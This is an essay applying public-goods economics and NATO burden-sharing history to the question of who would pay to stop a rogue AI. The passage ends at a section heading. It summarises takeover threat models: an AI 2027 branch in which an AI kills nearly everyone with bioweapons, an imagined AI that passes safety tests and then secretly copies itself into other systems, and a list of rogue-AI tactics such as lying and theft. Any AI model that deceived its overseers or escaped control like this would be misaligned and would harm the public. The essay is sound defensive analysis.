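# Collective action and free-riding among defenders against a rogue AI

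## Why having more AI on the defenders' side may not be enough

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of those entitled to direct it and is no longer under their control. Writers on AI risk have long debated whether such a system could overpower human institutions. A common answer is that many other AI systems, most of them still working for people, would resist it. The defenders are the firms, states and other bodies that could help to stop it, together with the AI systems that serve them.

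Defenders share an interest in stopping a rogue AI, but each has its own budget. When one defender acts, it spends its own resources, and the others become safer even if they did nothing. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. All the defenders would be better off if everyone contributed, but each would do better still by leaving the work to others. How reassuring their numbers should be depends partly on how well they could overcome this problem.

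### The balance-of-power argument

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, briefly states and then disputes the idea that many AI systems could keep one another in check, much as people do. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a fuller case for the idea in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker branch, an AI gains control of the world and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

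Buterin objects that the scenario greatly increases the leading AI's powers while leaving everyone else's roughly unchanged. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. Software developers with good AI can find the bugs in their code before they release it. A person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI would have a slightly weaker AI as an adviser. The defenders also don't need a complete victory, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a strong position.

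He attaches three conditions: the rogue AI must not control all the local bodies that run physical security, be able to hack all their defences at once, or dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to mount a defence. He therefore concludes that AI capability should spread widely enough that nobody gets very far ahead. Some of his opponents now want something similar. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a July 2026 plan by Kokotajlo and five others would spread power across more companies and countries while slowing research.

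Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, had already replied to the balance-of-power objection. He calls it reasonable against many horror stories about technology, but thinks it fails if AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. The total number and resources of AIs then matter against those of humans. To illustrate how many AIs there could be, he supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for one year, a workforce more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces.

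Karnofsky assumes the coordination for the sake of argument and leaves the case for it to other essays. One commenter objected that corporations will use AI to watch their own AI systems closely. The commenter added that an overseer can read any channel through which AIs of different owners might learn to trust one another, or join it while posing as an AI. Karnofsky replied that nobody should take such effective oversight for granted. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his picture leaves out geopolitics and the general messiness of the world.

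What follows assumes that most AI capacity does what its principals (the people and organisations entitled to direct it) ask of it, an assumption Karnofsky sets aside. This is a large assumption, and Amodei gives two reasons to doubt it. AI companies share training methods that may fail in the same way at the same time, and the cost of training may leave the world with a handful of base models from which all other systems derive. He also argues that, even if the assumption holds, a small fraction of misaligned AIs could do damage that well-behaved ones cannot always prevent where a technology favours attack over defence.

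If we grant the assumption, the several hundred million AI copies that Karnofsky describes would be on the defenders' side. But in his account, the company runs them to make money and improve its research, so they are already busy with work other than defense.

### Capacity and effort

Defenders' strength against a rogue AI depends on how much computing power they commit to stopping it, which can be far less than the total they own. The balance-of-power argument is based on the total. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders own 95 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a rogue AI has the other 5 per cent, a lead of nineteen to one. If defenders put 2 per cent of their share into finding and stopping the rogue AI, they are using 1.9 per cent of the world's total against its 5 per cent.

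More generally, suppose the rogue AI holds a share *r* of all capacity and uses all of it, and each unit of attack takes *k* units of defence to offset. Defenders must then commit at least a fraction *kr*/(1 − *r*) of their own capacity. If *r* is 5 per cent, this fraction is about 5 per cent when attack and defence are evenly matched (*k* = 1) and about 16 per cent when *k* is 3. Defenders could commit either amount, but some firm could have sold each unit to a customer instead.

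The protection Buterin describes depends heavily on uptake. He suggests that better air could cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, that telling people immediately that they are infected could cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to immunity could cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles. If each measure reached only half of the places or people concerned, spread evenly, the three factors would fall to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, and their product to a little under 3. A disease that an 18-fold reduction would stop might still spread easily after a reduction that small.

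Buterin agrees that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline, and he says universal adoption of defences against manipulation is very hard to achieve. In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo pressed him to write his own scenario, with a page on what people could start building today.

Besides cost and speed, another difficulty is that a building's owner pays for its air filter, while much of the benefit goes to visitors and the people they would have infected. In this way, clean air resembles a public good, which benefits everyone once it is provided, whether or not they paid, and which one party can benefit from without leaving less for others.

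Ten households on an unlit private lane face an everyday version of this problem. In this invented example, each lamp costs £100 and is worth £30 to every household, however many lamps there already are. If all ten households buy one, each pays £100 and gets £300 worth of light. But a household gains only £30 from the lamp it buys, so it is £70 better off not buying, whatever its neighbours do. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding. If every household reasons this way, the lane stays dark. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. All ten households would prefer the lane with ten lamps, but that outcome is not an equilibrium.

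Real neighbours often manage to light their lanes because they talk to each other and can see who has paid. Sometimes a lamp is worth £120 to one household alone, and that household buys one without waiting for the others. Economists used the same reasoning to build a formal model of military alliances. Defence against a rogue AI depends a good deal on how often a defender, like that household, would benefit enough from a protective measure to fund it alone.

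### Who pays for each task of defence

The answer varies by task. The table lists the tasks roughly in the order an incident would require them and shows who would ordinarily bear the costs and who would benefit. This allocation is inferred from incentives, and contracts or laws could change it.

| Task | What it involves | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Watching networks, cloud accounts and AI agents for signs of a rogue AI | The firm that does the watching, in staff, computing power and false alarms | That firm, if it is a target, and everyone whom the rogue AI would have reached later |
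| Attribute | Establishing who or what is behind an attack | The victim, a security company or a state agency | Everyone who must choose a response; the victim may care more about getting back to work |
| Warn | Telling others what happened and what to look for | The firm that speaks up, in embarrassment, legal risk and lost customers | Almost entirely other firms and the public |
| Patch | Closing the hole that the rogue AI used | The software's maker, which writes the fix, and each user, who installs it and accepts some downtime | The user first, then others, since the rogue AI has fewer machines to attack from |
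| Cut off computing power | Suspending accounts and shutting down servers | The cloud provider, and any customers whose legitimate work stops | Everyone whom the rogue AI could have attacked |
| Remove copies | Finding and deleting the rogue AI on machines with many owners in many countries | The machines' owners, or the companies and police who do the work for them | Everyone, though a surviving copy may undo much of the work |
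| Restore services | Rebuilding systems from clean backups | The victim, its insurer and sometimes the state | The victim and those who depend on its services |

Firms would do much of the patching and nearly all of the restoring out of self-interest, since their own business depends on both. They have less reason to warn others or cut off computing power. A cloud company that suspends a suspicious customer is certain to lose revenue, and if the suspicion was right, most of the harm it prevented would have fallen on others. The tasks also depend on one another. Firms don't patch a hole until someone reports it, so a victim that stays silent can delay patching that other firms would have done for their own benefit.

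Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, describe an imaginary incident that follows most of this sequence. The essay is speculative, and Barten says AI assisted with about half of it. A logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests, then quietly copies itself into neighbouring systems and breaks into the industrial controls of partner warehouses. Cybersecurity monitors, perhaps run by a separate agency, notice odd encrypted traffic, and independent monitors notice that the system is using far more computing power than its job requires. A crisis centre that serves several organisations connects the two alerts, and its staff isolate the servers, fix the vulnerabilities and shut the system down.

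The story is a convincing enough account of how layers of defence can make up for one another's failures. But it begins with the outside monitors already in place, the crisis centre staffed and the partners willing to cooperate. No single firm has a strong reason to pay for these.

### Handicaps of the law-abiding side

A defender that is willing to help may still be weaker than one would expect from its hardware. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the all-round abilities of a person), argued this in a 2022 passage that Max Ra quotes in a reply to him. Byrnes wrote that out-of-control AGIs would have "asymmetric advantages over good AGIs". They can steal resources, lie to people, manipulate institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They also don't have to coordinate people with different beliefs and goals. That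 last advantage would remain even if every defender were generous with its money, because generous people still disagree about what to do.

Barten and Martin argue that a defensive AI's legal powers depend on the kind of body that runs it, because the people behind the AI answer for what it does. A private security company may protect its clients' systems but has few rights on anyone else's servers. A police force can act only after someone has broken the law, and only on its own territory. An army can act abroad but risks starting a war, and a security service runs a similar risk if others discover its operations. An AI that advised a head of government, or itself carried out the functions of a state, could do whatever the constitution allows. The owner of the dangerous system may also refuse consent, either seeing no threat or wanting that system to win. Looser rules would help, but Barten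 and Martin warn that such rules could pose their own threats.

Liability also makes overseers cautious, which slows down any AI that needs their approval. An overseer who wrongly shuts down a hospital's servers is certain to be blamed personally, while leaving a rogue AI running will most likely harm somebody else.

Max Ra doubted that the advantages on Byrnes's list add up to an overall advantage, and expected the human environment to be very hostile to any AGI that nobody had verified as good, or that turned out to lie, cheat and steal. This view has much to support it, since defenders have lawful access to money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and the help of the authorities, as Barten and Martin acknowledge. Much of the hostility would also need no agreement among defenders, because a bank that turns away an unverified AI is protecting itself. Buterin similarly prefers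 to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down the wolves. Free-riding is less of a problem for this kind of defence, because whoever pays for it gets a good part of the protection. But a rogue AI that every bank turns away may still have its servers and copies, and removing those mainly benefits people other than whoever does the work.

Seth Herd (2024) argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that even if every AGI obeys its owner, the owners face a prisoner's dilemma with many players and a single round, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. If he is right, each defender will also hold back part of its capacity to guard against the other defenders. In a comment on Barten and Martin's essay, Herd adds that the kind of defences they describe might hold off AGI for months or years but would not stop an AI that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level.

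The two camps disagree less about that limit than they seem to. A participant in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* wrote that the world can perhaps live with misaligned AIs so long as they are not the most powerful ones, and Buterin calls defence unrealistic where one actor is very far ahead. Cooperation among defenders may come too late to matter if the rogue AI is that strong, and it is hardly needed if the AI is so weak that any large firm could stop it to protect its own business. Free-riding decides the outcome in the cases between, where the defenders could stop the rogue AI together but none has enough reason to do it alone.

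## Why each defender spends too little, and what military alliances show

How much defenders underspend depends on how much of the benefit from its own effort each one keeps. Economists calculate the shortfall by comparing the amount of a public good that would be best for a group with the amount its members provide when each acts in its own interest. In the 1960s, two economists tested the resulting theory against the budgets of a military alliance.

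### The best amount and the voluntary amount

Someone buying bread compares the price of another loaf with what it is worth to them. Another unit of a public good benefits everybody at once, so a group should compare its cost with the sum of what it is worth to all the members, and keep adding units until that sum falls to the cost of one more. Economists call this rule the Samuelson condition. Paul Samuelson published it in 1954 in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, which he later described as a mathematical version of an older theory from Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. A member acting alone compares the same cost with only its own part of the sum, so it stops too early.

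A simple model gives the size of the shortfall. Suppose that *n* equal defenders each choose an effort *e*, and that *E* is their total effort. Every unit of the total is worth *b* to each defender, whoever supplied it. A defender's own effort costs it *ce*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before, because a firm first moves the staff and servers that it will miss least. Its payoff is

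*bE* − *ce*²/2.

A defender that raises its effort a little gains *b* and gives up *ce* per extra unit. It stops where the two are equal, at *e* = *b*/*c*. But a unit of effort is worth *nb* to the whole group, so the group does best when each defender supplies *nb*/*c*. When each decides for itself, ten defenders each supply a tenth of the effort that would be best for the group, and a hundred defenders each supply a hundredth.

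Suppose there are ten defenders and, for illustration, *b* and *c* both equal 1. If each acts only in its own interest, each supplies 1 unit and gets a payoff of 9.5. If each supplied 10 units, each would get 50. But a defender that cut its effort to 1 unit while the other nine still supplied 10 would get 90.5, so a bare promise to supply 10 is unlikely to hold.

In the model, each defender's effort stays at *b*/*c* however many others there are, so doubling the number of defenders doubles the total defence. This gives some support to people who find a large number of defenders reassuring. However, the best total quadruples, because twice as many defenders can supply effort and each unit of effort protects twice as many.

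### When one defender has more at stake

Real defenders differ in size, and this changes who pays. Suppose now that effort costs the same per unit for everyone and that each further unit of defence is worth less than the last. A defender's payoff is

*v* ln(*E*) − *e*,

where ln is the natural logarithm and *v* measures how much the defender has at stake. One more unit is worth *v*/*E* to it and costs 1. It therefore wants the total to reach *v*, and it adds nothing if the others already provide that much.

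Suppose four defenders have stakes of 10, 4, 3 and 3 (the numbers are again invented), and each unit of defense costs 1. The defender with the largest stake pays for 10 units by itself. Another unit would then be worth only 0.4 to the second defender and 0.3 to each of the other two, so they pay nothing. But it would be worth 2 to the four together, twice its cost, and as a group they would do best with 20 units in total.

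The three smaller defenders would refuse to share the cost of those 20 units in proportion to the stakes, even though that split looks fair. The table shows each defender's payment, then its payoff, under three arrangements.

| Stake | Each looks after itself | 20 units, costs in proportion to stakes | 20 units, a deal that all four prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | pays 10, gets 13.0 | pays 10, gets 20.0 | pays 15, gets 15.0 |
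| 4 | pays 0, gets 9.2 | pays 4, gets 8.0 | pays 2, gets 10.0 |
| 3 | pays 0, gets 6.9 | pays 3, gets 6.0 | pays 1.5, gets 7.5 |
| 3 | pays 0, gets 6.9 | pays 3, gets 6.0 | pays 1.5, gets 7.5 |

In any deal that leaves all four better off than before, the largest defender contributes more than 13 of the 20 units, although it has only half of the total stake. Appeals to the smaller defenders' generosity don't help much either. If the one with a stake of 4 volunteered 3 units, the largest would cut its contribution to 7, and the total would still be 10.

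How much a group spends also depends on how its stakes are divided. One owner with the whole stake of 20 would pay for 20 units. Four owners with stakes of 10, 4, 3 and 3 would together pay for 10 units, and four with stakes of 5 each would together pay for only 5. This complicates the proposals by Buterin and by Kokotajlo and his co-authors to spread AI power more widely. Their proposals might well make it harder for any single AI to take over, but if the stakes spread out along with the capability, the proposals also remove the defender with the most reason to pay.

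### Would the largest AI firms and states pay anyway?

A handful of companies and states control most of the computing power that could stop a rogue AI, and they could lose everything in a bad enough incident. So one might expect them to pay for the defence whatever anyone else did. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues use the term "privileged group", from the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, for a group with the resources and the incentive to provide a public good regardless of what others contribute. They suggest that great powers might play this part in AI safety, for example by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves.

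Cooperation is also easier in small groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's example of two neighbours who own a meadow together. They can agree to drain it because each knows that if he backs out, the project ends. A thousand owners couldn't do this, since each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. *The Free Rider Problem* adds that even without an agreement, contributing can be worth it for an individual when there are few contributors and the good is important. Someone who would dodge the taxes that fund a large police force might join a local patrol if there were no police.

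*Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Warwick, shows when this works. Two allies can each defend the whole region or only their homeland. Defending the region costs *C*, which they split if both do it, and success is worth *B* to each. If *C* is 10 and *B* is 8, an ally that defends the region alone loses 2, so neither does it, although both would gain 3 by sharing the cost. If *B* is 15, an ally that acts alone gains 5, but it would gain 15 if the other acted alone, so each may hold back in the hope that the other will act.

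These arguments make it likely that large defenders would pay for some defence, but they don't show that it would be enough. The largest of the four defenders in the table stops at 10 units because it ignores what an eleventh would be worth to the others. If stopping the rogue AI took 15 units, the defence would fail, even though the four together valued 15 units at more than they cost.

A company may also spend too little on the common defence even when it could lose everything, because the value of extra spending depends on how far it lowers the chance of that loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a company is worth £500 billion, and that spending another £1 billion would lower the chance of a ruinous incident by a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction is worth £0.5 billion to its shareholders, so they would turn the spending down. If the incident would cost the world £50 trillion,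 the same reduction is worth £50 billion to everyone together. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so they don't count the rest of the harm. A large state has many more lives and much more property to protect, so it is a more plausible candidate than any firm for paying alone.

Competition weakens the firms' motive further. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that AI companies may invest too little in safety because time and money spent on it could have gone into reaching the market first. They list five conditions that help companies to cooperate:

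- the companies trust one another
- they all gain a great deal if they all cooperate
- they all lose a great deal if none of them does
- a company that cooperates alone loses little
- a company that lets the others down gains little.

A rogue AI meets the condition about shared losses better than almost any other threat. The conditions about acting alone are harder to meet, because a company that gives a tenth of its servers to the common defence has fewer to sell, and a rival that gives nothing can take its customers.

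Askell and colleagues add two qualifications. Firms are under less pressure to hurry when late entrants do better than pioneers, as they often do. Companies also consist of people who care about more than profit, so a purely profit-seeking firm is a kind of worst case. Both points apply here, and the second may be stronger, because executives and engineers would be among a rogue AI's victims. But even a chief executive who wants to help must justify the spending to investors while rivals spend less.

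A great power that acts alone will choose the defence that suits itself. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers could end up racing one another if they don't coordinate their decisions, which would undo part of the good they were providing.

### Defences that mainly protect their owner

The model for equal defenders needs only one change to cover work that firms do largely for their own sake, such as restoring their own services. Suppose that each unit of a defender's own effort also brings it a private benefit *p*, which nobody else shares. Its payoff becomes

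*bE* + *pe* − *ce*²/2.

A defender now supplies (*b* + *p*)/*c*, while the best amount is (*nb* + *p*)/*c*. With ten defenders (*n* = 10) and *b* = 1, a defender with no private benefit (*p* = 0) supplies 10 per cent of the best amount. That share rises to 55 per cent if *p* is 10 and 91 per cent if *p* is 90.

*p* is large for a firm that tests its backups or patches its own servers, and small for one that helps fund a shared monitoring centre or spends a week helping to trace a rogue AI through other companies' networks. Many measures fall in between, as car brakes do. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a part that could make them slower to stop. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the people in the car, but only the buyer decides how much to pay for good ones.

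Some protection makes other people less safe. If a rogue AI needs servers and can use anyone's, guarding one company well may only divert it to another. Each firm then has a reason to spend more than is best for the group, to avoid being the easiest target. A firm's total security budget is therefore a poor measure of what it contributes to the common defence. An industry could spend heavily on security and still have almost nobody looking for a rogue AI outside the firms' own buildings.

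### What two economists found in NATO

Military alliances face the same problem with much larger budgets. Each member of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) pays for its own forces, which help deter an attack on any member. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) thought that each country's national interest could explain why the larger members spent a bigger share of their income on defence, and why the alliance kept failing to raise the number of divisions that its own members had called necessary. Some people had instead blamed the smaller countries for shirking, or credited the United States with higher morals.

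In their model, the forces of a country's allies act like extra income. The country gets some defence for nothing and spends part of what it saves on other things, so its own defence budget falls as its allies' budgets rise. They illustrate this with two invented countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which are alike except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and income. Suppose Big Atlantis also pays for twice as much defence. Another unit would then be worth twice as much to it as to Little Atlantis but cost each of them the same, so either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less. Big Atlantis therefore ends up paying more than its proportional share.

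They tested this on the 1964 budgets of 14 NATO members. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The correlation was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level and held up when they allowed for income per person. For 1960, the correlation was 0.635. The model predicts the same pattern in other organisations, and they found it among 97 members of the United Nations, where larger countries came closer to paying their full assessments.

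A correlation of 0.49 across only 14 countries could easily have other explanations. A better test came from the alliance's shared depots and pipelines. Each country paid the whole cost of any extra troops it raised, but the members split the cost of these installations by negotiated percentages. Olson and Zeckhauser expected the burden on the larger countries to shrink, because a country that pays only part of the cost of each unit has less reason to stop early. They found a correlation of −0.538 between a country's income and the share of that income it spent on the installations. Relative to its income, Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States. The smaller countries also had other reasons to pay, since the installations stood in continental Europe and eventually became the host country's property. Even so, the same countries behaved quite differently under the two ways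 of sharing costs, which is hard to explain by national character.

Zeckhauser later wrote that the United States had been getting as much help as it should have expected. He saw the same pattern in OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. When its members had to cut production to keep the price up, Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts.

The theory allows an exception for extreme danger. A country that fears for its survival may put everything it saves through its allies' efforts back into defence, and then the largest ally no longer bears a disproportionate share of the burden. Between 1941 and 1944, for example, Britain maintained or even increased its war effort as the United States added more and more strength to the Allied side. If a rogue AI frightened people enough, large and small defenders might respond in the same way. They would still fall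 short of the best amount, because Olson and Zeckhauser found no exception to that part of the theory. Fear on that scale would also probably come only after the incident had begun, too late to build monitoring systems or train staff.

The theory also covers spending that serves two purposes. When Portugal raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, it pursued its own aim and may also have strengthened NATO. In the 1964 figures, it had the second-smallest economy and spent the second-largest share on defence. Todd Sandler and other economists later developed this idea as "joint products", where a single outlay yields both a private and a shared benefit. The private benefit has the same effect as *p* in the model above. Nuclear deterrence is close to a pure public good, because the threat of retaliation can cover another ally at little extra cost. A tank brigade mostly protects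 the stretch of border where it stands, so the country that owns that border has a strong reason to pay for it.

Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that quarrels between allies can make an alliance stronger, since countries that distrust one another keep larger forces. Rivalry between AI companies, or between the United States and China, might similarly lead each side to buy better monitoring and more spare computing power than it otherwise would. The benefit is smaller if each side reserves that capacity for guarding against the other, as Herd's argument suggests it would.

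### NATO spending from 2014 to 2026

Recent NATO budgets fit parts of the theory and cast doubt on others. In 2014 the allies set a goal of spending 2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence by 2024, according to Ahram Online's *NATO says defense spending rose 20 percent last year* (2026). According to the website Defence Matters, the pledge also called for at least a fifth of that money to go on major equipment, and in 2023 the allies made 2 per cent a minimum rather than a target. At The Hague in 2025 they agreed to spend 5 per cent by 2035. That comprises 3.5 per cent of GDP for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and 1.5 per cent for related measures, such as cybersecurity and stronger bridges (Newsmax, *NATO Sees Sharp Uptick in Europe, Canada's Defense Spending*, 2026).

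NATO's European members and Canada spent $574 billion on defence in 2025, more than twice the 2014 level after inflation, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. In March 2026 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, reported that every ally had reached 2 per cent in 2025. But figures NATO released in July showed that Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic had fallen short, with Albania lowest at 1.48 per cent, according to HotNews.ro's *Doar cinci state NATO vor atinge în 2026 noua țintă de 3,5%* (2026). In its *Defence Investment Update* (2026), NATO expects five of the 32 allies to meet the 3.5 per cent guideline in 2026 and 17 to meet the guideline for related spending.

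The United States still pays more than its share, by about the same margin as in the 1960s. On Olson and Zeckhauser's figures, it had 60 per cent of the members' combined output in 1964 and paid for about 71 per cent of their defence. It recently had 52 per cent of the allies' GDP, and in 2025 it accounted for about 60 per cent of their defence spending. Much of this spending serves US interests in other parts of the world, as European governments have long pointed out, so not all of it counts as a subsidy to Europe.

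But size no longer predicts who spends the largest share of national income. In 2026 estimates reported by HotNews.ro, Lithuania spends the most, at 5.33 per cent, followed by Estonia, Latvia and Poland, and all four border Russia. Greece is next at 3.65 per cent, and has long armed itself partly against Turkey, a fellow ally. The United States spends 3.17 per cent, Germany 2.69 and Belgium, far from the frontier, 2. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for this, expecting a country on the enemy's border to value defence more than its size would suggest. The pattern also fits the theory of joint products, because an army on the Lithuanian border protects Lithuania more than it protects other allies.

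Donald Trump's pressure on the allies tests another of their claims. They thought a large ally couldn't credibly threaten to stop defending the others, because it would lose most if the defence failed and any ally that fell would strengthen the enemy. Trump has hinted that the United States might leave, and European defence budgets have risen. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also gave European governments a strong reason to spend, and we can't separate the two causes using total spending alone. But the threat seems at least to have worried them. Such a threat may be believable when the largest member values the common defence less than it used to.

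This record is partly encouraging for defenders against a rogue AI, because independent parties did more than double their spending on a shared danger. But it took them eleven years and a major war nearby, and three of them were still below the old target a year after its deadline.

### What allies owe one another

Peacetime spending doesn't determine which allies will fight. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the parties treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on them all. Each must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. An ally can't lawfully ignore the attack, but it may choose to send only equipment instead of an army. Article 3 requires the allies to build up their ability to resist an attack but doesn't say how much they must spend. The spending percentages agreed in 2014 and 2025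 are political commitments rather than part of the treaty.

In March 2026, Trump complained that NATO allies had done "absolutely nothing" to help with Iran, Newsmax reported. Article 5 did not oblige them to help, because it covers attacks in Europe and North America. A similar defense promise among AI defenders would also leave much open. The parties would have to decide whether software with no state behind it had carried out an armed attack, and a company that had promised to do whatever it thought necessary could meet that obligation by sending a few engineers while keeping its servers running for customers.

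Political scientists call it buck-passing when several states face the same aggressor and each tries to leave the job of confronting it to another. The usual example is Europe in the 1930s, when Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would contain Germany. The danger is that the state left to confront the aggressor may lose and leave the aggressor stronger. Germany took over the Czech arms industry in 1939 and used Czech tanks against France the following year, and after France fell Britain had a far harder war to fight. A rogue AI could similarly gain from every data centre it captured, so a company that left a weaker rival to cope alone might then face an attacker with the rival's computers as well as its own.

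This gives large defenders a selfish reason to protect small ones. It also gives the small ones a reason to spend less, since they can expect help whether or not they have paid for it. Olson and Zeckhauser saw the same thing in military alliances, where countries that share an enemy tend to treat one another as allies even without a treaty.

### Where the comparison with alliances breaks down

NATO exists mainly to deter, and deterrence is unusually easy to share. The same threat of retaliation can protect 14 countries or 32. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that fighting is different, because an army normally needs more troops to hold more ground. Defending against a rogue AI would often resemble fighting in this respect, since a team of specialists clearing one company's network can't clear another's on the same day. Some of what defenders produce, such as a software patch or a description of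 how the attacker behaves, takes almost no effort to share, and the theory fits these cases well. Skilled people and computing power are limited, so defenders would have to decide whom to help first, which makes it easier to refuse help to those who hadn't contributed.

It is also harder to predict where a rogue AI would attack, because it has no border. Lithuania spends heavily on defense because it knows roughly where an attack would come from. An AI company doesn't know this, and its managers can tell themselves that the attack will probably begin somewhere else. Defenders against a rogue AI would therefore include no obvious counterpart to the four allies that now spend the most.

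Unlike the Soviet Union, which no NATO member created, a rogue AI is quite likely to come from one of the defenders. The company that lost control of it would know the most about it and would have strong legal reasons to help stop it, but also some reasons to keep quiet. Blomquist and colleagues insist that treating AI safety as everybody's responsibility shouldn't make the leading developers less accountable. If courts or regulators made a developer pay for the harm its system caused, it would have a much larger stake in the defence than it has in any of the models above.

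States can also raise taxes, and they publish budgets that their allies can compare. In the long quarrel over NATO's target of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence, everyone could see the numbers. Companies cannot raise money or report their spending in quite the same way. If a company claimed to have set aside a tenth of its computing power for defence, outsiders would find it hard to check whether it was using those machines to look for a rogue AI or to train its next product.

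Every model in this section adds the defenders' efforts together, so a unit of effort from one defender counts as much as a unit from another. This assumption is reasonable for a shared monitoring budget, but it fits poorly where a rogue AI can get in through the least protected network (a weakest-link good) or where a single good enough detector would serve everyone (a best-shot good).

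## When the weakest or the strongest defender decides the outcome

If nine cloud companies shut out a rogue AI but a tenth lets it stay, the AI can keep running. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to disable it, failed attempts at nine other laboratories don't matter. The outcome depends on the weakest defender in the first case and the strongest in the second, so adding up the defenders' efforts makes little sense. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that the amount of a public good may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the least effort or on the greatest.

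Suppose three defenders contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. The table shows how much defence they get under each rule and how much one more unit of effort would add.

| What the level depends on | Defence now | If the weakest adds a unit | If the strongest adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Least effort (weakest-link good) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Greatest effort (best-shot good) | 9 | 9 | 10 |

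Someone with one unit of help to give could waste it by misjudging which rule applies.

### Who sets the level

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies the three rules to computer systems that several people maintain. In his model, each party gains *v* if the system works and gives up *c* for each unit of effort, and the chance that the system works rises with their combined effort. The outcome depends on each party's ratio of *v* to *c*. If efforts add up, the party with the highest ratio does all the work and the rest free-ride, as the smaller defenders did in the four-defender example above. If only the least effort counts, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort, because the others only match it.

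A weakest-link good gives parties little reason to free-ride, because a party that cuts its effort lowers the level of the good for itself too. Varian finds that when all the parties are alike, each is willing to supply the effort that is best for the group, regardless of the group's size.

Problems arise when the defenders' stakes differ. Suppose the same four defenders have stakes of 10, 4, 3 and 3 and a payoff of *v* ln(*E*) − *e*, but *E* is now the smallest of their efforts. The two defenders with stakes of 3 want to supply no more than 3 units each, so all four supply 3, although the group would do best if each supplied 5. The largest defender would gain 3.1 if all four moved to 5. It could pay 0.5 to each of the two smallest defenders and 0.2 to the one with a stake of 4, on condition that they supplied 5 units, and still gain 1.9.

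The parties may not supply even 3 units each. If each expects the others to supply only 1 unit, none gains by supplying more, so 1 unit each is also a Nash equilibrium. Hirshleifer and Varian both expect the parties to settle on the highest equilibrium, which every party prefers. This is plausible if the parties know one another well. But Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"* that when each party knows only its own costs, even the best equilibrium falls short of what the group could achieve.

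Varian treats a best-shot good like a sum, with the keenest party making all the effort. With the four defenders, the outcome can be worse. If the defender with a stake of 4 puts 4 units into a countermeasure, the defender with the largest stake can't top it up to 10. It would have to put 10 units into a better one of its own, for a payoff of 13.0, but it gets 13.9 by using the existing one and contributing nothing. The group may therefore end up with a defence of 4, when it would have 10 if efforts added up.

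Experiments fit this pattern. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. However, their players moved in turn, which Varian shows removes the worse weakest-link equilibria because the first player knows the other will match its effort up to a point. The experiments are therefore a less reliable guide to defenders who must act without seeing the others' choices.

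Adding defenders also lowers the chance of success when every defender must succeed, but raises it when one success is enough. Suppose that each of ten cloud providers has a 90 per cent chance of shutting out a rogue AI, independently of the others. The chance that all ten succeed is 35 per cent, and with a hundred providers it is about 0.003 per cent. But if each of ten laboratories independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding a countermeasure, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. Spreading AI capability more widely, as Buterin proposes, would therefore help the search for countermeasures but could make it harder to shut out a rogue AI completely. It would help the search less if the laboratories used similar methods and tended to fail together.

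### Sorting the tasks of defence

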